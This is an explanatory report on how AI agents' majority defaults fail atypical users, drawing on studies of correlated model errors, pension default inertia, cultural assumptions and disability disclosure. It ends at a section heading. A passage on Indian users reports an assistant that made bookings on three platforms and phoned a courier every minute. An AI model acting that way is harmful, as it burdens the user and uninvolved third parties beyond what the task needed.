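Suppose three agents are each wrong for 10% of users. If their errors are independent, all three fail only 1 user in 1,000, and almost everyone can find one that works. If they all fail the same people, 100 users in 1,000 have no agent that works for them. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this kind of shared failure *outcome homogenisation*. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In the second case, the ratio would be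 100 (10% divided by 0.1%).

Bommasani and colleagues suspected that systems built from shared components would fail the same people. Their experiments supported this for shared training data. For systems built on the same underlying model, the results were mixed and depended largely on how developers adapted the model to each task.

Commercial products show the same pattern. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined nine systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On one set of spoken digits, three speech recognisers had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%.

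Improvements did little for the cases that all three systems had got wrong. These cases made up 27% of the mistakes an improving system could have fixed, but on average only 10% of the mistakes it did fix.

Those systems are older than today's agents, but language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random picks. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *VakyArth* (2026) tested four models on implied meaning in Indian languages, a skill an agent needs when a user hints at something. In one task, all four failed on the same 24.7% of items, and on 41.7% of those about social uses of language.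 In a multiple-choice task, models that chose wrongly tended to pick the literal reading.

The later stages of training seem to make models agree more with each other. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave ten models a job vacancy and two applicants and asked which one to call for interview. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine models chose the other person more than half the time. The models' early versions excluded 5.6% of applicants, and the versions with later training excluded 17.3%. Bone and colleagues attribute most of the rise to closer agreement about qualifications, and employers would want that agreement. But applicants over 40 were excluded more often (20.1%) than younger ones (14.5%).

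Whether models agree more than they should depends on the comparison. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed one of the datasets Kim and colleagues used, allowing for some questions being harder than others. Most of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some of it reversed. They also found that this adjustment can hide real similarity, because a question that near-identical models all get wrong will look hard. A user whom every agent fails bears the same loss whether the agents are too similar or the request is hard. The cause still affects the remedy, because a wider choice of agents won't help if the request is hard for all of them.

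*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes the best case for worrying less. If the number of jobs is fixed, employers who share an algorithm change who goes without a job, but not how many people do. This argument doesn't carry over well to an agent's guesses, because guessing one family's diet correctly doesn't prevent the agent from guessing another's correctly. Hedden and Raghavan accept that varied algorithms would help more people if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, and an agent's guesses are closer to that case. They also doubt that a shared algorithm would reject the same people year after year, since a good one would respond to changes such as new credentials, but a family's diet seldom changes between bookings.

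Competition could still produce agents that suit different people. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that developers can converge in overall performance while keeping distinct strengths. But companies may have little reason to serve a small group. In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) model a market where platforms choose which model to offer and users choose the platform that serves them best. A platform's payoff is the share of users it attracts, weighted by how well it serves them.

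Suppose one model scores 0.9 for the 90% of users who are typical and 0.4 for the rest, while a second scores 0.8 and 0.9. If two platforms both offer the first model, each has a payoff of 0.425. A platform that switched to the second would win every atypical user but lose all the typical ones, and its payoff would fall to 0.09. Both therefore keep the first model, and atypical users get a score of 0.4 when the second model would give them 0.9. With ten platforms, each would get only 0.085 from the first model, so one of them would gain by switching. Adding models doesn't necessarily help atypical users. In an example from Wei and colleagues, both platforms switch to a newly available model, and average quality falls from 0.85 to 0.84 at the expense of minority users.

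A minority wouldn't need a separate agent if the existing ones adapted to each user. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that if providers can tailor their models to individual users, competition can give each user results comparable to those of a model built entirely in that user's interest. The proof requires that the providers' aims, taken together, are close enough to what users want. Under the same condition, if each provider has to treat all users alike, the market can settle into a state where users learn nothing useful from the models.

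## Why do wrong defaults stay in place, and for whom?

Even if no agent suits a user, they can still correct an agent's guesses one at a time. Much of economists' evidence on how often people change settings chosen for them comes from workplace pensions, where the *default* is whatever happens to an employee who does nothing. Many employees keep a default that suits them badly, and low earners tend to keep it longer than high earners. This evidence applies only partly to agents, because an employee can read a pension default on a form, while an agent's user may never learn what the agent assumed.

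### A company that changed its default

On April 1, 1998, a large American health care and insurance company changed how employees joined its 401(k), a retirement plan that takes savings out of each paycheck. Until then, employees had to sign up, decide how much to save and choose investments. The company then began enrolling all new hires automatically, putting 3% of their pay in a money market fund, which is safe but usually grows slowly. Employees could leave the plan or change the savings rate or investment at any time.

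In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, when each group had worked there for 3 to 15 months. Participation in the plan was 37% in the earlier group and 86% in the later one. It rose most among those who had been least likely to sign up, including young, low-paid, Black and Hispanic employees.

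Among employees hired later, 61% had exactly the settings the company had picked, with 3% of pay going into the money market fund. Only about 1% of employees hired earlier had that combination. So people can stay with a default that few would choose on their own.

Automatic enrolment at 3% probably led some people to save less. Madrian and Shea calculated that if it had only added people who would otherwise have saved nothing, about 53% of new employees would have been saving 3%, but 65% were. The extra 12% of new employees would apparently have joined anyway at some other rate, and three-quarters of participants who had signed up for themselves saved 6% or more.

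Later studies found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 field studies of automatic enrolment, covering employers from the US Army to British firms with as few as two employees. All 13 used default savings rates between 1% and 6% of pay.

| Range across studies | Within about a year | After two to five years |
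|---|---|---|
| Rise in participation (percentage points) | 26 to 91 | 12 to 36 |
| Employees still saving at the default rate | 36% to 72% | 22% to 64% |

The effects of defaults vary too widely for any single figure to be much use in predicting what an agent's users will do.

### Effort, advice and reference points

The simplest explanation for why people keep a default is that changing it takes effort. An employee in a retirement plan has to learn the options, work out which is best and make the change. The benefit comes decades later, so the work is easy to put off. In Madrian and Shea's data, the roughly 15% of new employees who left the plan altogether did so in their first month. Choosing a better savings rate or fund was more complicated and took much longer. At first, 92% of automatically enrolled participants had both the default savings rate and the default fund, and after 15 months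 57% still did.

Agent users may behave similarly. They can quickly reject a hotel they dislike, but may put up with a poor travel plan because they would have to work out a better one.

A second explanation is that people take the default as a recommendation. The best evidence comes from employees hired before the change, who were never enrolled automatically. They had to choose their own investments, so they had no default to leave in place. Yet those who joined the plan after the change were much more likely to choose the money market fund than those who had joined before it. Madrian and Shea concluded that some employees read the new default as advice from their employer.

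The third explanation is that a default becomes the *reference point* against which people judge the alternatives. People generally dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, and giving up the default feels like a loss. A starting figure can also pull later choices towards it. Among new employees who had changed at least one setting, about 30% still had all their savings in the money market fund, compared with about 6% of participants hired earlier. The new employees had already made the effort to change something, so inertia alone can't explain this, although implied advice might.

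Madrian and Shea also describe a natural experiment with car insurance. New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers choose between a cheaper policy with a limited right to sue and a more expensive one with the full right. The cheaper policy was the default in New Jersey, where 20% of policies included the full right to sue. In Pennsylvania, where the full right was the default, 75% did.

If effort is the main reason users keep wrong defaults, a button that changes the number of beds should help a lot. It would help less if users assume the agent had a good reason for choosing two beds. And if users treat the first hotel on the screen as their reference point, they may correct the room but keep the hotel, even when a different one would suit them better.

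### Who stays with a default that doesn't fit

Some defaults are so far from what people want that most reject them. Beshears and colleagues studied a company in the United Kingdom that enrolled new employees in a savings plan at 12% of pay. The company matched none of the first 12% an employee saved but all of the next 6%. Almost nobody should have wanted to save exactly 12%, because a person who saved less one year and more the next could save a similar total and get some of the match.

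Of the 671 employees in the study, 35% had never changed the rate by their third month, and 25% still hadn't after 12 months. In comparable studies of plans with a 3% default, 33% to 71% of employees were still at the default rate.

Employees who were saving 12% after a year were paid less than their colleagues, with an average salary about a third lower than the researchers would have predicted from the salaries of people who chose other rates. Low earners do not seem to have stayed at 12% because it suited them, since employees with below-median pay who did change their rate moved further from 12% than better-paid colleagues did (6.9 percentage points on average, against 6.0). Beshears and colleagues therefore think low earners faced higher barriers to making a decision, such as procrastination or a lack of financial knowledge. However, they had data from only one company and no comparison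 group that had joined without automatic enrolment.

The same employees were much more willing to accept the company's choice of investments, which 66% never changed. Nearly half of all employees (48%) had changed their savings rate but not their investments. Perhaps people had some idea of how much they wanted to save but little idea of how to invest it. An agent's user might likewise spot a wrong departure date at once but accept whatever cancellation terms came with the room.

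An employee who likes the default and one who hasn't got round to changing it both do nothing, so inertia is hard to tell from agreement. In *Who Is Easier to Nudge?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2016) used the timing of changes to separate the two. Suppose 20 employees switch to a 5% savings rate in their fourth month and 15 more do so in their fifth. If everyone who wants 5% has the same chance of switching each month, that chance must be a quarter. This means 80 people were waiting at the start of the fourth month, 20 of them switched, and 15 of the remaining 60 switched in the fifth. The other 45 still want 5% but haven't acted.

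The researchers applied this method to ten large American firms. Among employees who wanted a rate other than the default, low earners were 10.2 percentage points more likely than high earners to still be at the default after two years. Part of the gap arose because the defaults were low, and so closer to what low earners wanted, which made switching less urgent. When the researchers gave both groups the same mix of preferred rates in their calculations, the gap was still 7.1 points, so about 70% of the original gap was due to low earners switching more slowly even when they wanted the same rate.

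Younger employees were also slower to switch than older ones, but the study found no meaningful difference between men and women. It also didn't establish why low earners were slower. They may have procrastinated more, known less about finance, trusted the implied advice more, or had less to gain from switching.

A company that runs agents could try the same calculation on its own records to estimate how many users have a wrong setting. It would work best for a setting that users can see and change at any time, such as a saved seat preference. It would work less well for a single hotel booking, because the records would have no later months in which slower users might correct the choice.

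### Good defaults, bad defaults and knowledge

Pension records rarely show whether a default was good for a particular person. *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, by Mrkva, Posner and colleagues, avoided this problem by using questions with a mathematically best answer. In the first study, 825 people made five financial decisions, such as which of two credit card debts to pay off first. For each question, the researchers preselected the best answer, a worse answer or nothing, and participants could change the selection.

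People chose the best answer 78% of the time when it was preselected, 71% of the time with no default and 62% of the time when a worse answer was preselected. The researchers combined education, occupation and income into a measure of socioeconomic status. Defaults affected people in the lower half of that measure more than twice as much as people in the upper half. Good defaults therefore narrowed the gap between the two halves, and the gap was wider with bad defaults than with good ones.

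A lack of relevant knowledge seems to explain much of the link between socioeconomic status and the effect of defaults. When the researchers accounted for people's skill with numbers and financial literacy, status no longer made a detectable difference. The knowledge that mattered depended on the subject. In a later study of health decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic, defaults had less effect on people who were good with health-related numbers, but financial literacy had no detectable influence. The link with status was less reliable than the link with knowledge. It was absent from the fifth study, which combined survey panel members with business students, though defaults again had more effect on people with less financial knowledge.

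Participants didn't expect defaults to influence them. On average, they predicted they would answer correctly 65% of the time with a good default and 64% with a bad one. Mrkva and colleagues found no sign that the people most affected by defaults were more aware of this influence. Warning users to watch for an agent's assumptions may therefore do little for those who most need the warning.

### Defaults that failed or faded

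Low earners don't always go along with a default. *When a Nudge Isn't Enough*, by Bronchetti, Dee and colleagues, describes a 2010 experiment at eight free tax-preparation sites outside Philadelphia. The 259 participants had an average income of about $18,000 and were due an average refund of about $1,900. The tax preparer asked some of them whether they wanted to put part of their refund into US savings bonds. For the others, part of the refund would go into bonds unless they chose otherwise.

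The default made no detectable difference. About 9% of each group bought bonds, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out even a fifth of the effect earlier studies found in retirement plans. Nearly 70% of participants had trouble paying bills, and only 17% planned to save any of their refund. The tax preparers thought people refused the bonds mainly because they already intended to spend the money.

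The setting also differed from a pension plan in that participants had to decide on the spot, with the preparer in front of them, and could not accept the bonds now and change their minds later. The experiment therefore can't show whether the default failed because people had firm plans or because they couldn't put off the decision. Either reason would give some hope that users will reject an agent's wrong default. For example, a Muslim user who sees "dinner at a steakhouse, no halal options" on an approval screen has a firm preference and must decide before the agent books.

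Even in retirement plans, defaults have less effect over the long run than early studies suggested. Many employees soon change jobs, many withdraw much of their savings when they leave, and many opt out of scheduled increases in their savings rate. Taking this behaviour into account, *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income in the nine plans studied. The Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* reports that, at firms that introduced automatic enrolment and scheduled increases together, the estimated gain fell from 3.5% of income to 0.8% once the researchers used employees' actual behaviour.

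Part of the effect disappears because people change jobs or spend the money, so its decline doesn't show that most people eventually notice a wrong default and fix it. Time also helps less with an agent's guesses, because a family that spends a weekend in the wrong hotel can't make up for it over the next four years.

### When the user never sees the default

An employee can look up the default savings rate. With a silent default, the user has to suspect that the agent assumed something, find out what it was and decide whether it matters before they can correct it. The retirement studies mostly measure what people do about a default they could see. They provide much less evidence on how likely people are to notice a default, which separately affects a user's expected loss.

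*Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2021) makes a related distinction between how hard it is to opt out and how hard it is to get the information needed to decide whether to. It argues that people don't always keep a default when that information is hard to get, since some opt out without knowing what they are giving up. For example, a user might swap a hotel for a prettier one without realising that the agent had picked the first for its step-free entrance.

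Agents probably make it easier to opt out of a default. A user can ask for a third bed in one sentence, which is easier than choosing a pension fund. But it is harder for the user to find out that a default is wrong, since a confirmation may not mention something like stairs.

Whether checking an agent's guess is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is wrong for that user. Suppose a check takes $3 worth of effort, correcting a mistake costs $2, an uncaught mistake costs $10, and the user finds mistakes only by checking. A check saves $8 when the guess is wrong, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above 37.5% (3/8). It is not worthwhile for a typical user for whom the agent is wrong 10% of the time.

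An atypical user for whom the agent is wrong half the time should check every booking. The check costs $3 and half the time the user pays another $2 for a correction, so the expected loss falls from $5 to $4. But a user who has only heard that the agent is right nine times out of ten, which is true for users in general, will skip the check as a typical user would and lose an extra $1 per booking on average.

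### Trusting an agent that seems to know you

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) offers early evidence that people can trust an agent more than its performance justifies. Twelve people in the United Kingdom helped design agents to express their preferences about home energy. Each person filled in a long survey, and a language model used the answers to write a description of them. In an interview of about an hour, each participant corrected the description, compared the agent's answers with their own in three scenarios, and helped refine the agent when the answers differed.

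Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when Fell gave the participants and their agents new scenarios, their answers matched only some of the time. They matched most often where most participants agreed and least often where participants' views diverged. The agents resembled one another more than the participants did. When asked whether they supported or opposed a proposal, some participants chose "neither", but the agents never did.

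One scenario involved charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever a participant and an agent took opposite sides, the participant opposed the idea and the agent supported it. The participants worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents focused on the benefits to the electricity grid. Nobody had discussed car charging in the interviews, so the agents had no specific information about participants' views on it.

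Fell gives several reasons why participants might have been too confident. They had mostly seen the agent do well, because the interview gave them a chance to fix its bad answers. People also tend to value things they helped to make, and to accept flattering general descriptions as personal. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. No participant could see that the other agents were giving similar answers. Seeing this might have warned them that their own agent was less personal than it seemed.

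The study had 12 participants, too few to show how common overtrust is. Many people have no settled views on energy tariffs, so some of the mismatches may have arisen because participants changed their minds between the interview and the survey. The agents only answered questions, and participants generally wanted an agent to start with advice before acting for them. Still, the study suggests that a default's implied recommendation could be stronger with an agent than with a pension plan. An employer's default is plainly the same for everyone, but a user who has spent an hour describing their life to an agent may mistake a generic guess for a personal one.

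### Does the evidence extend to culture, disability and household type?

The studies of who keeps a default mainly measure income, age, sex and knowledge, so applying their findings to cultural minorities, disabled people or unusual households is an inference. Madrian and Shea also report that 71% of Black employees had exactly the default settings, compared with 59% of white and 57% of Hispanic employees. But these figures don't adjust for pay, which also differed between employees who kept the default and those who didn't, and they concern savings rates, not customs or needs that set a group apart.

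The inference is safest for people who are atypical and also have a low income or little experience with the task, and weaker for people who know their own needs well. Knowledge of the subject protects people from bad defaults, so a wheelchair user who has dealt with hotels for years may be better than most at rejecting an unsuitable room. But the user can apply that knowledge only if they find out about the stairs before the agent pays.

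## What do majority defaults cost people from cultural minorities?

When an agent has no information about where a user lives or which customs they follow, and fills the gap with a majority default, it may give advice that doesn't apply, create extra work or write in a way that doesn't sound like the user. Researchers have often shown that language models make such assumptions, but have rarely measured the harm to users. A cultural minority here is any group, however large, whose habits are uncommon in the agent's reference population.

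### Rules from the wrong country

Questions about taxes, pensions or employment have different answers in different countries. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tests which country's rules a model assumes when the user doesn't name one. Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", in matching English and Chinese versions, and gave them to four models from American developers and three from Chinese ones.

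The researchers also varied the *system prompt*, the instruction a developer gives a model before the user types anything. The first condition had no system prompt, the second asked for a helpful, direct and concise answer, and the third demanded a single best answer. One annotator labelled all 2,520 responses by hand with the country whose laws or agencies each relied on. A second annotator relabelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 125.

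| System prompt | English question: US rules | English question: no single country | Chinese question: Chinese rules | Chinese question: no single country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 23.6% | 71.7% | 51.0% | 47.9% |
| Helpful, direct and concise | 25.2% | 73.3% | 45.2% | 53.1% |
| Single best answer only | 74.5% | 8.8% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Responses in the "no single country" columns either compared several countries or stuck to general principles. The models usually answered English questions this way unless the researchers demanded a single answer. When they had to give one, they mostly used American rules, though 16% of responses used the rules of another place, such as the United Kingdom or India. For questions in Chinese, the models used Chinese rules about half the time in every condition and almost never used American ones. All seven models showed these tendencies, whichever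 country they came from.

A chatbot can avoid the problem by comparing several countries, but an agent filling in a benefits form has to choose one. Unless the agent can find the user's country in an address or an old email, it is in a similar position to models in the single-answer condition.

The models behaved as if the language of the question showed where the user lived, which is closer to stereotyping than to applying one majority default to everybody. This guess works for a Chinese speaker in Shanghai, but immigrants and students abroad often write in the language they find most comfortable while living under another country's rules, so they are the most exposed to errors. If a Chinese student in Germany asks in Chinese about overtime pay, the model may well describe Chinese labour law.

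AI agents are more likely to guess wrong for people who have recently moved, and these people are less likely to notice the mistake because they don't yet know which agencies and deadlines to expect. Wang and Suresh warn that they may contact the wrong agency, follow a procedure that doesn't apply, or overlook help they are entitled to.

Native English speakers can have the same problem. Wang and Suresh cite a report of Canadian accountants correcting AI tax guidance that applied American rules. They also cite a guide to UK employment disputes that warns that general chatbots bring in foreign law and miss tribunal deadlines.

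The audit measured how models behave, not whether they harmed anyone. Its prompts were bare phrases, whereas a real user might give context, such as having just started a job in Toronto, or notice that the answer was for the wrong country and ask again. The audit also can't establish why the language made such a difference. The Chinese wording might carry other cues, and companies can add hidden instructions to models that researchers access over the internet.

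### Which users do default answers fit best?

An earlier paper, *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), collected everyday and technical questions whose best answer depends on some fact about the user, such as their age, income or culture. For each such fact, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered up to 1,000 questions without knowing anything about the user. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of user, on a scale from 1 to 5.

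The answers tended to suit people from Western cultures, people with middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. The paper plots the average ratings but doesn't state the size of the gaps, so we can conclude who was better served but not by how much.

The ratings also came from a model, and human raters agreed with it only partly. On 25 questions for each of three attributes, the correlation between human and model ratings was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The result for culture is therefore tentative, and the result for income is even weaker. If the rating model shared GPT-4o's Western assumptions, it may have missed some of the poor fit.

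Newer work partly supports the finding. When the models in Wang and Suresh's study committed to one country, they leaned towards the United States in English but not in Chinese, so a model's default isn't Western in every language.

The language of a question can affect how suitable the answer is, even when the country is clear. At a conference in October 2026, Lora Aroyo of Google DeepMind described asking AI the same questions about Singaporean culture in three of the country's official languages. About 60% of the answers were suitable in English, 50% in Malay and 40% in Tamil, according to a Korean news report, *구글 딥마인드의 지적..한국어 하는 AI, 한국 문화 오류 커* (심, 2026). On these figures, someone who asks in Tamil gets unsuitable answers one and a half times as often as someone who asks in English (60% against 40%). A bilingual Singaporean can switch to English for a better answer, but switching is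 also extra work.

Aroyo blames a Western-centred default that models fall back on when they don't fully process what a user has written. Models may also be worse at Tamil, and the two explanations are hard to separate. The Week's *Africa's AI challenge* quotes an estimate that even the best models typically score 10 to 30 percentage points lower on tests in African languages than in English.

Aroyo's team also collected questions about several Asian cultures, and the questions about Korea produced the highest rate of culturally unsuitable answers. Some of these answers ignored Korean honorifics, the verb endings and vocabulary that show respect. Such a mistake might only irritate a user who reads the answer, but an agent that made it in an email to the user's boss could make the user look rude.

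### Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, came closest to measuring an unequal burden. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each person wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity, and festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. For 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, GPT-4o suggested how to continue the sentence whenever they paused, and they could press a key to accept. The others wrote without help.

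| | Indian writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per piece without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per piece with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Reduction in time | 35% | 30% |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% |
| Pieces in which the writer changed or deleted an accepted suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |

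Americans and Indians both saved time, and the difference between their savings was small enough to be due to chance. But Indians accepted more suggestions to save a similar amount of time, so each one helped them less than it helped Americans. Agarwal and colleagues propose that the suggestions may have suited Indians less well, or that Indians may have kept accepting them after they stopped being useful.

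The difference in editing doesn't establish that Indian writers had more to correct. The researchers called it statistically significant, but they drew 100 random samples of the pieces and compared the two sets of 100 percentages as if they were independent observations. With enough samples, almost any gap would pass that test. The percentages had a standard deviation across samples of 4.2 points for Indians and 4.8 for Americans, so a gap of about 4 points could easily be chance. Indian writers also accepted more suggestions, which gave them more opportunities to change at least one.

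It provides better evidence that the writing itself changed. Essays by Indians and Americans were more alike when both groups had suggestions, mainly because Indians moved towards the Americans' usual style. The researchers also trained a program to tell whether a text's author was Indian or American. It was right 90.6% of the time for pieces written without suggestions and 83.5% for those written with them. For the leave emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

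Writers had no reason to mention Indian food or festivals in the emails, so the suggestions must have affected style as well as subject matter. Better grammar doesn't explain the change, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

The essays also became more general. Without suggestions, one Indian participant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali and lighting the house with earthen lamps. An essay written with suggestions described "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which would suit almost any festival. An essay about biryani written without suggestions mentioned the Malabar style of cooking and a date chutney, while one written with suggestions praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices".

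GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. Its first suggestion for the celebrity was nearly always a Western figure and never matched the person an Indian participant wrote about. Most participants ignored these suggestions. Christmas was the favourite festival of 3 of the 24 Indians who wrote unaided and 5 of the 36 who had suggestions, almost the same share. Three people who had suggestions chose sushi, compared with none who wrote unaided. These numbers are too small to show that the suggestions changed anyone's choice.

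Whether the change in style harmed the writers depends on what they wanted. Some may have been glad that their email sounded American. The survey afterwards asked about their background and values, but not whether they liked the result. Participants saw every suggestion before accepting it, while someone whose agent writes and sends a whole email has less chance to notice that the style isn't theirs.

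### Advice that assumes an American family

A model has to guess more when it advises on a family dispute than when it writes an essay about food, because good advice depends on what relatives owe one another. In The Jakarta Post, an anthropologist from the University of Puget Sound who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years describes a friend who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle such a dispute. The chatbot answered in perfect Indonesian, advising him to put his own preferences first, speak directly and consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect his boundaries. The anthropologist considers the advice American and at odds with the importance many Indonesians place on family consensus and harmony.

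The anthropologist then tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Indonesian ideas that are hard to translate. One was *malu*, which dictionaries translate as shame or embarrassment. Anthropologists describe it as an awareness of one's place among other people, which someone might feel after speaking out of turn in front of elders. The models mentioned this social side when asked to define the word, but all three treated *malu* as a private emotion when a question only used it to describe a situation. One typical answer recommended self-reflection and building confidence.

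So the models had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it unless asked. A test of definitions alone would have missed the problem. An agent might make the same mistake in practice. If a user in Surabaya asks it to reply to an uncle who wants to borrow money, the agent may be able to explain how Indonesians avoid embarrassing an older relative and still send the uncle a blunt refusal.

The article doesn't report how many questions the anthropologist asked or how often each model gave the American-style answer, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is. Some Indonesians would also welcome advice to set firmer boundaries with their families, and a model that always recommended harmony would fail them. According to the article, Chinese models already lean toward harmony. When asked about a disagreement at work, they tend to recommend silence or indirect phrasing, while Western models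 recommend correcting the colleague directly but in private.

The friend noticed that the advice felt wrong, but the anthropologist suspects that many users wouldn't. People watching a foreign film know it is foreign and can interpret it accordingly. Muslim viewers in the Nigerian city of Kano, for example, have read Bollywood films as lessons in Islamic propriety. A chatbot's advice has no visible country of origin, and it comes in the user's own language from something that seems attentive and sympathetic. This makes the default American assumption unusually hard to detect.

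### Personal agents outside rich countries

The new personal agents may make the same assumptions when they book and buy things for people. Лубнина's column *Воспользоваться ИИ-агентами смогут не все*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, summarises reporting on Muse and Dots by Rest of World, which covers technology outside the West. Language models handle many languages less well than English. What people mean also often depends on family, community and informal ties, and an agent without this context imposes Western habits.

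Some of the poor fit comes from limits on what an agent can access, rather than from its assumptions about the user. According to the same column, an agent can buy from a vegetable seller at a market only if the seller has an online shop, stock records and a way to take payment. An agent shopping for a family that always buys from such a stall would otherwise have to go elsewhere, probably to a supermarket, even if it had information about the family's habits.

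Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* describes a feature that lets Muse phone businesses in the United States to book a haircut or check whether something is in stock. An agent could also phone a restaurant to ask whether its meat is halal instead of guessing. Where it can't call, it has to rely on what the restaurant's website mentions.

Early users in India report both extra work and help. Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp* describes a consultant in Bengaluru who asked an assistant called Faff to arrange a courier. The assistant made bookings on three platforms, and the user had to deal with a delayed refund and stop the assistant from phoning the courier every minute. The calls also burdened the courier, who had never chosen to use an agent. Another user's assistant spotted a tax notice in an email, asked for the login details and dealt with it. The agent handled the courier errand badly,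 but nothing in the account suggests that it misjudged local customs.

People whose languages have little online text may give up before they reach that stage. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) describes a user who asks for an email in Tamil and gets a muddled draft in English, and suggests that such users may decide the tools aren't worth the trouble. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI to meet needs of the global majority*, countries where languages with little online text dominate use AI less, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Poor service driving people away could explain this, but so could other differences between countries.

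An AI tool can fit someone's culture badly and still be well worth using, and many people outside rich countries are keen on AI. allAfrica reports a 2026 survey of 1,864 adults aged 18 to 35, mostly in Africa and South Asia. Some called AI tools "Americanised", and a woman in Uganda said AI had little information about her language, Luganda, or her culture, and so made more mistakes about them. Yet nearly 80% of respondents expected AI to improve education and learning, and young people in lower-income countries were generally more optimistic than those in the United Kingdom. Two-thirds of respondents used AI every day, so the survey may have missed many people who tried it and gave up.

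### What changes once the model has been told?

The best reason to expect less harm is that models often adapt once they know more about the user. Before the writing experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-4o offered Western suggestions by default but switched to Indian ones when the text already had an Indian setting. During the experiment, participants in both countries accepted 9.2% of the suggestions they saw in the first third of a piece and 15.9% in the last third, perhaps because the model had more text to work from by then. The Indian user with the tax notice benefited in a similar way, because the agent could tell from the notice which country's rules applied.

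Companies also intend to adapt their models to particular countries. In *Our approach to localization*, OpenAI says that AI should use local languages and accents, respect local laws and reflect local norms. This is a goal rather than a measured result, and a version built for one country could still fail that country's minorities.

When Malaviya and colleagues told GPT-4o about the user before it answered, its answers still suited some users better than others. The differences were largest between users who wanted different lengths and levels of detail, but they were also large between users of different genders and ages.

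Users from cultural minorities also have to give the model more background. An American can get American advice by typing one sentence, while an Indonesian may have to explain how families make decisions before asking about a quarrel with a brother. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the user's location when it matters, or at least state which country it has assumed. This works well for a country, which a user can name in one word, but it is harder for a family's customs because the user may not realise that the model has assumed different ones.

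## What do majority defaults cost disabled people?

Disabled people often have to tell an AI agent about a need before it accounts for it, and sometimes the agent doesn't even then. They may also find its mistakes harder to catch. A blind user, for example, can't glance at the screen to see which of several hotels the agent picked. The evidence comes mostly from small studies and tests with invented questions, so it shows how these problems arise better than how common they are.

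### Describing a need

For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Participants included people who were blind or hard of hearing and people with physical disabilities, chronic illnesses or mental health conditions. Eight reported more than one kind of disability. Most used an assistant regularly, and two had cut back substantially.

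When researchers asked participants whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six began by describing an instruction they had given it. One blind participant asks for answers without stray asterisks, which a screen reader (software that reads the screen aloud) can read out one by one. Another has told ChatGPT about their wheelchair so that it suggests places they can get into, but has never named the underlying condition. Participants gave a diagnosis mainly when the question was medical, or when they hoped the assistant would infer all its effects from the name. Typing "I have spinal muscular atrophy" is quicker than listing each movement a person can't make.

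The assistants never asked participants about their disabilities. One participant said, "I tell AI my disability. I tell people when they ask." Users therefore have to work out in advance which facts will matter, including facts about a place or task they don't yet know. However, no participant suggested that assistants should ask about disability, and one was uncomfortable with the idea of profiling questions.

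The *disclosure burden* is the work and loss of privacy involved in telling an agent how one differs from its default. The work is harder for people who type slowly, as two participants did. Six participants found it easier to tell an assistant than a person, because an assistant doesn't judge them. One had known Uber and Lyft drivers to cancel after learning that the passenger was blind. Three others told assistants less than they would tell someone they trusted, because a company stores the conversation. A participant who had written their disability into an assistant's settings was quickly rejected for an internship at the company that made the assistant, and wondered whether anyone had looked at their chats.

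Keeping quiet is also easier for people who have other help. One of the more guarded participants pointed out that they had a sighted spouse and a paid visual interpreter, which many blind people lack.

### When the assistant ignores what it knows

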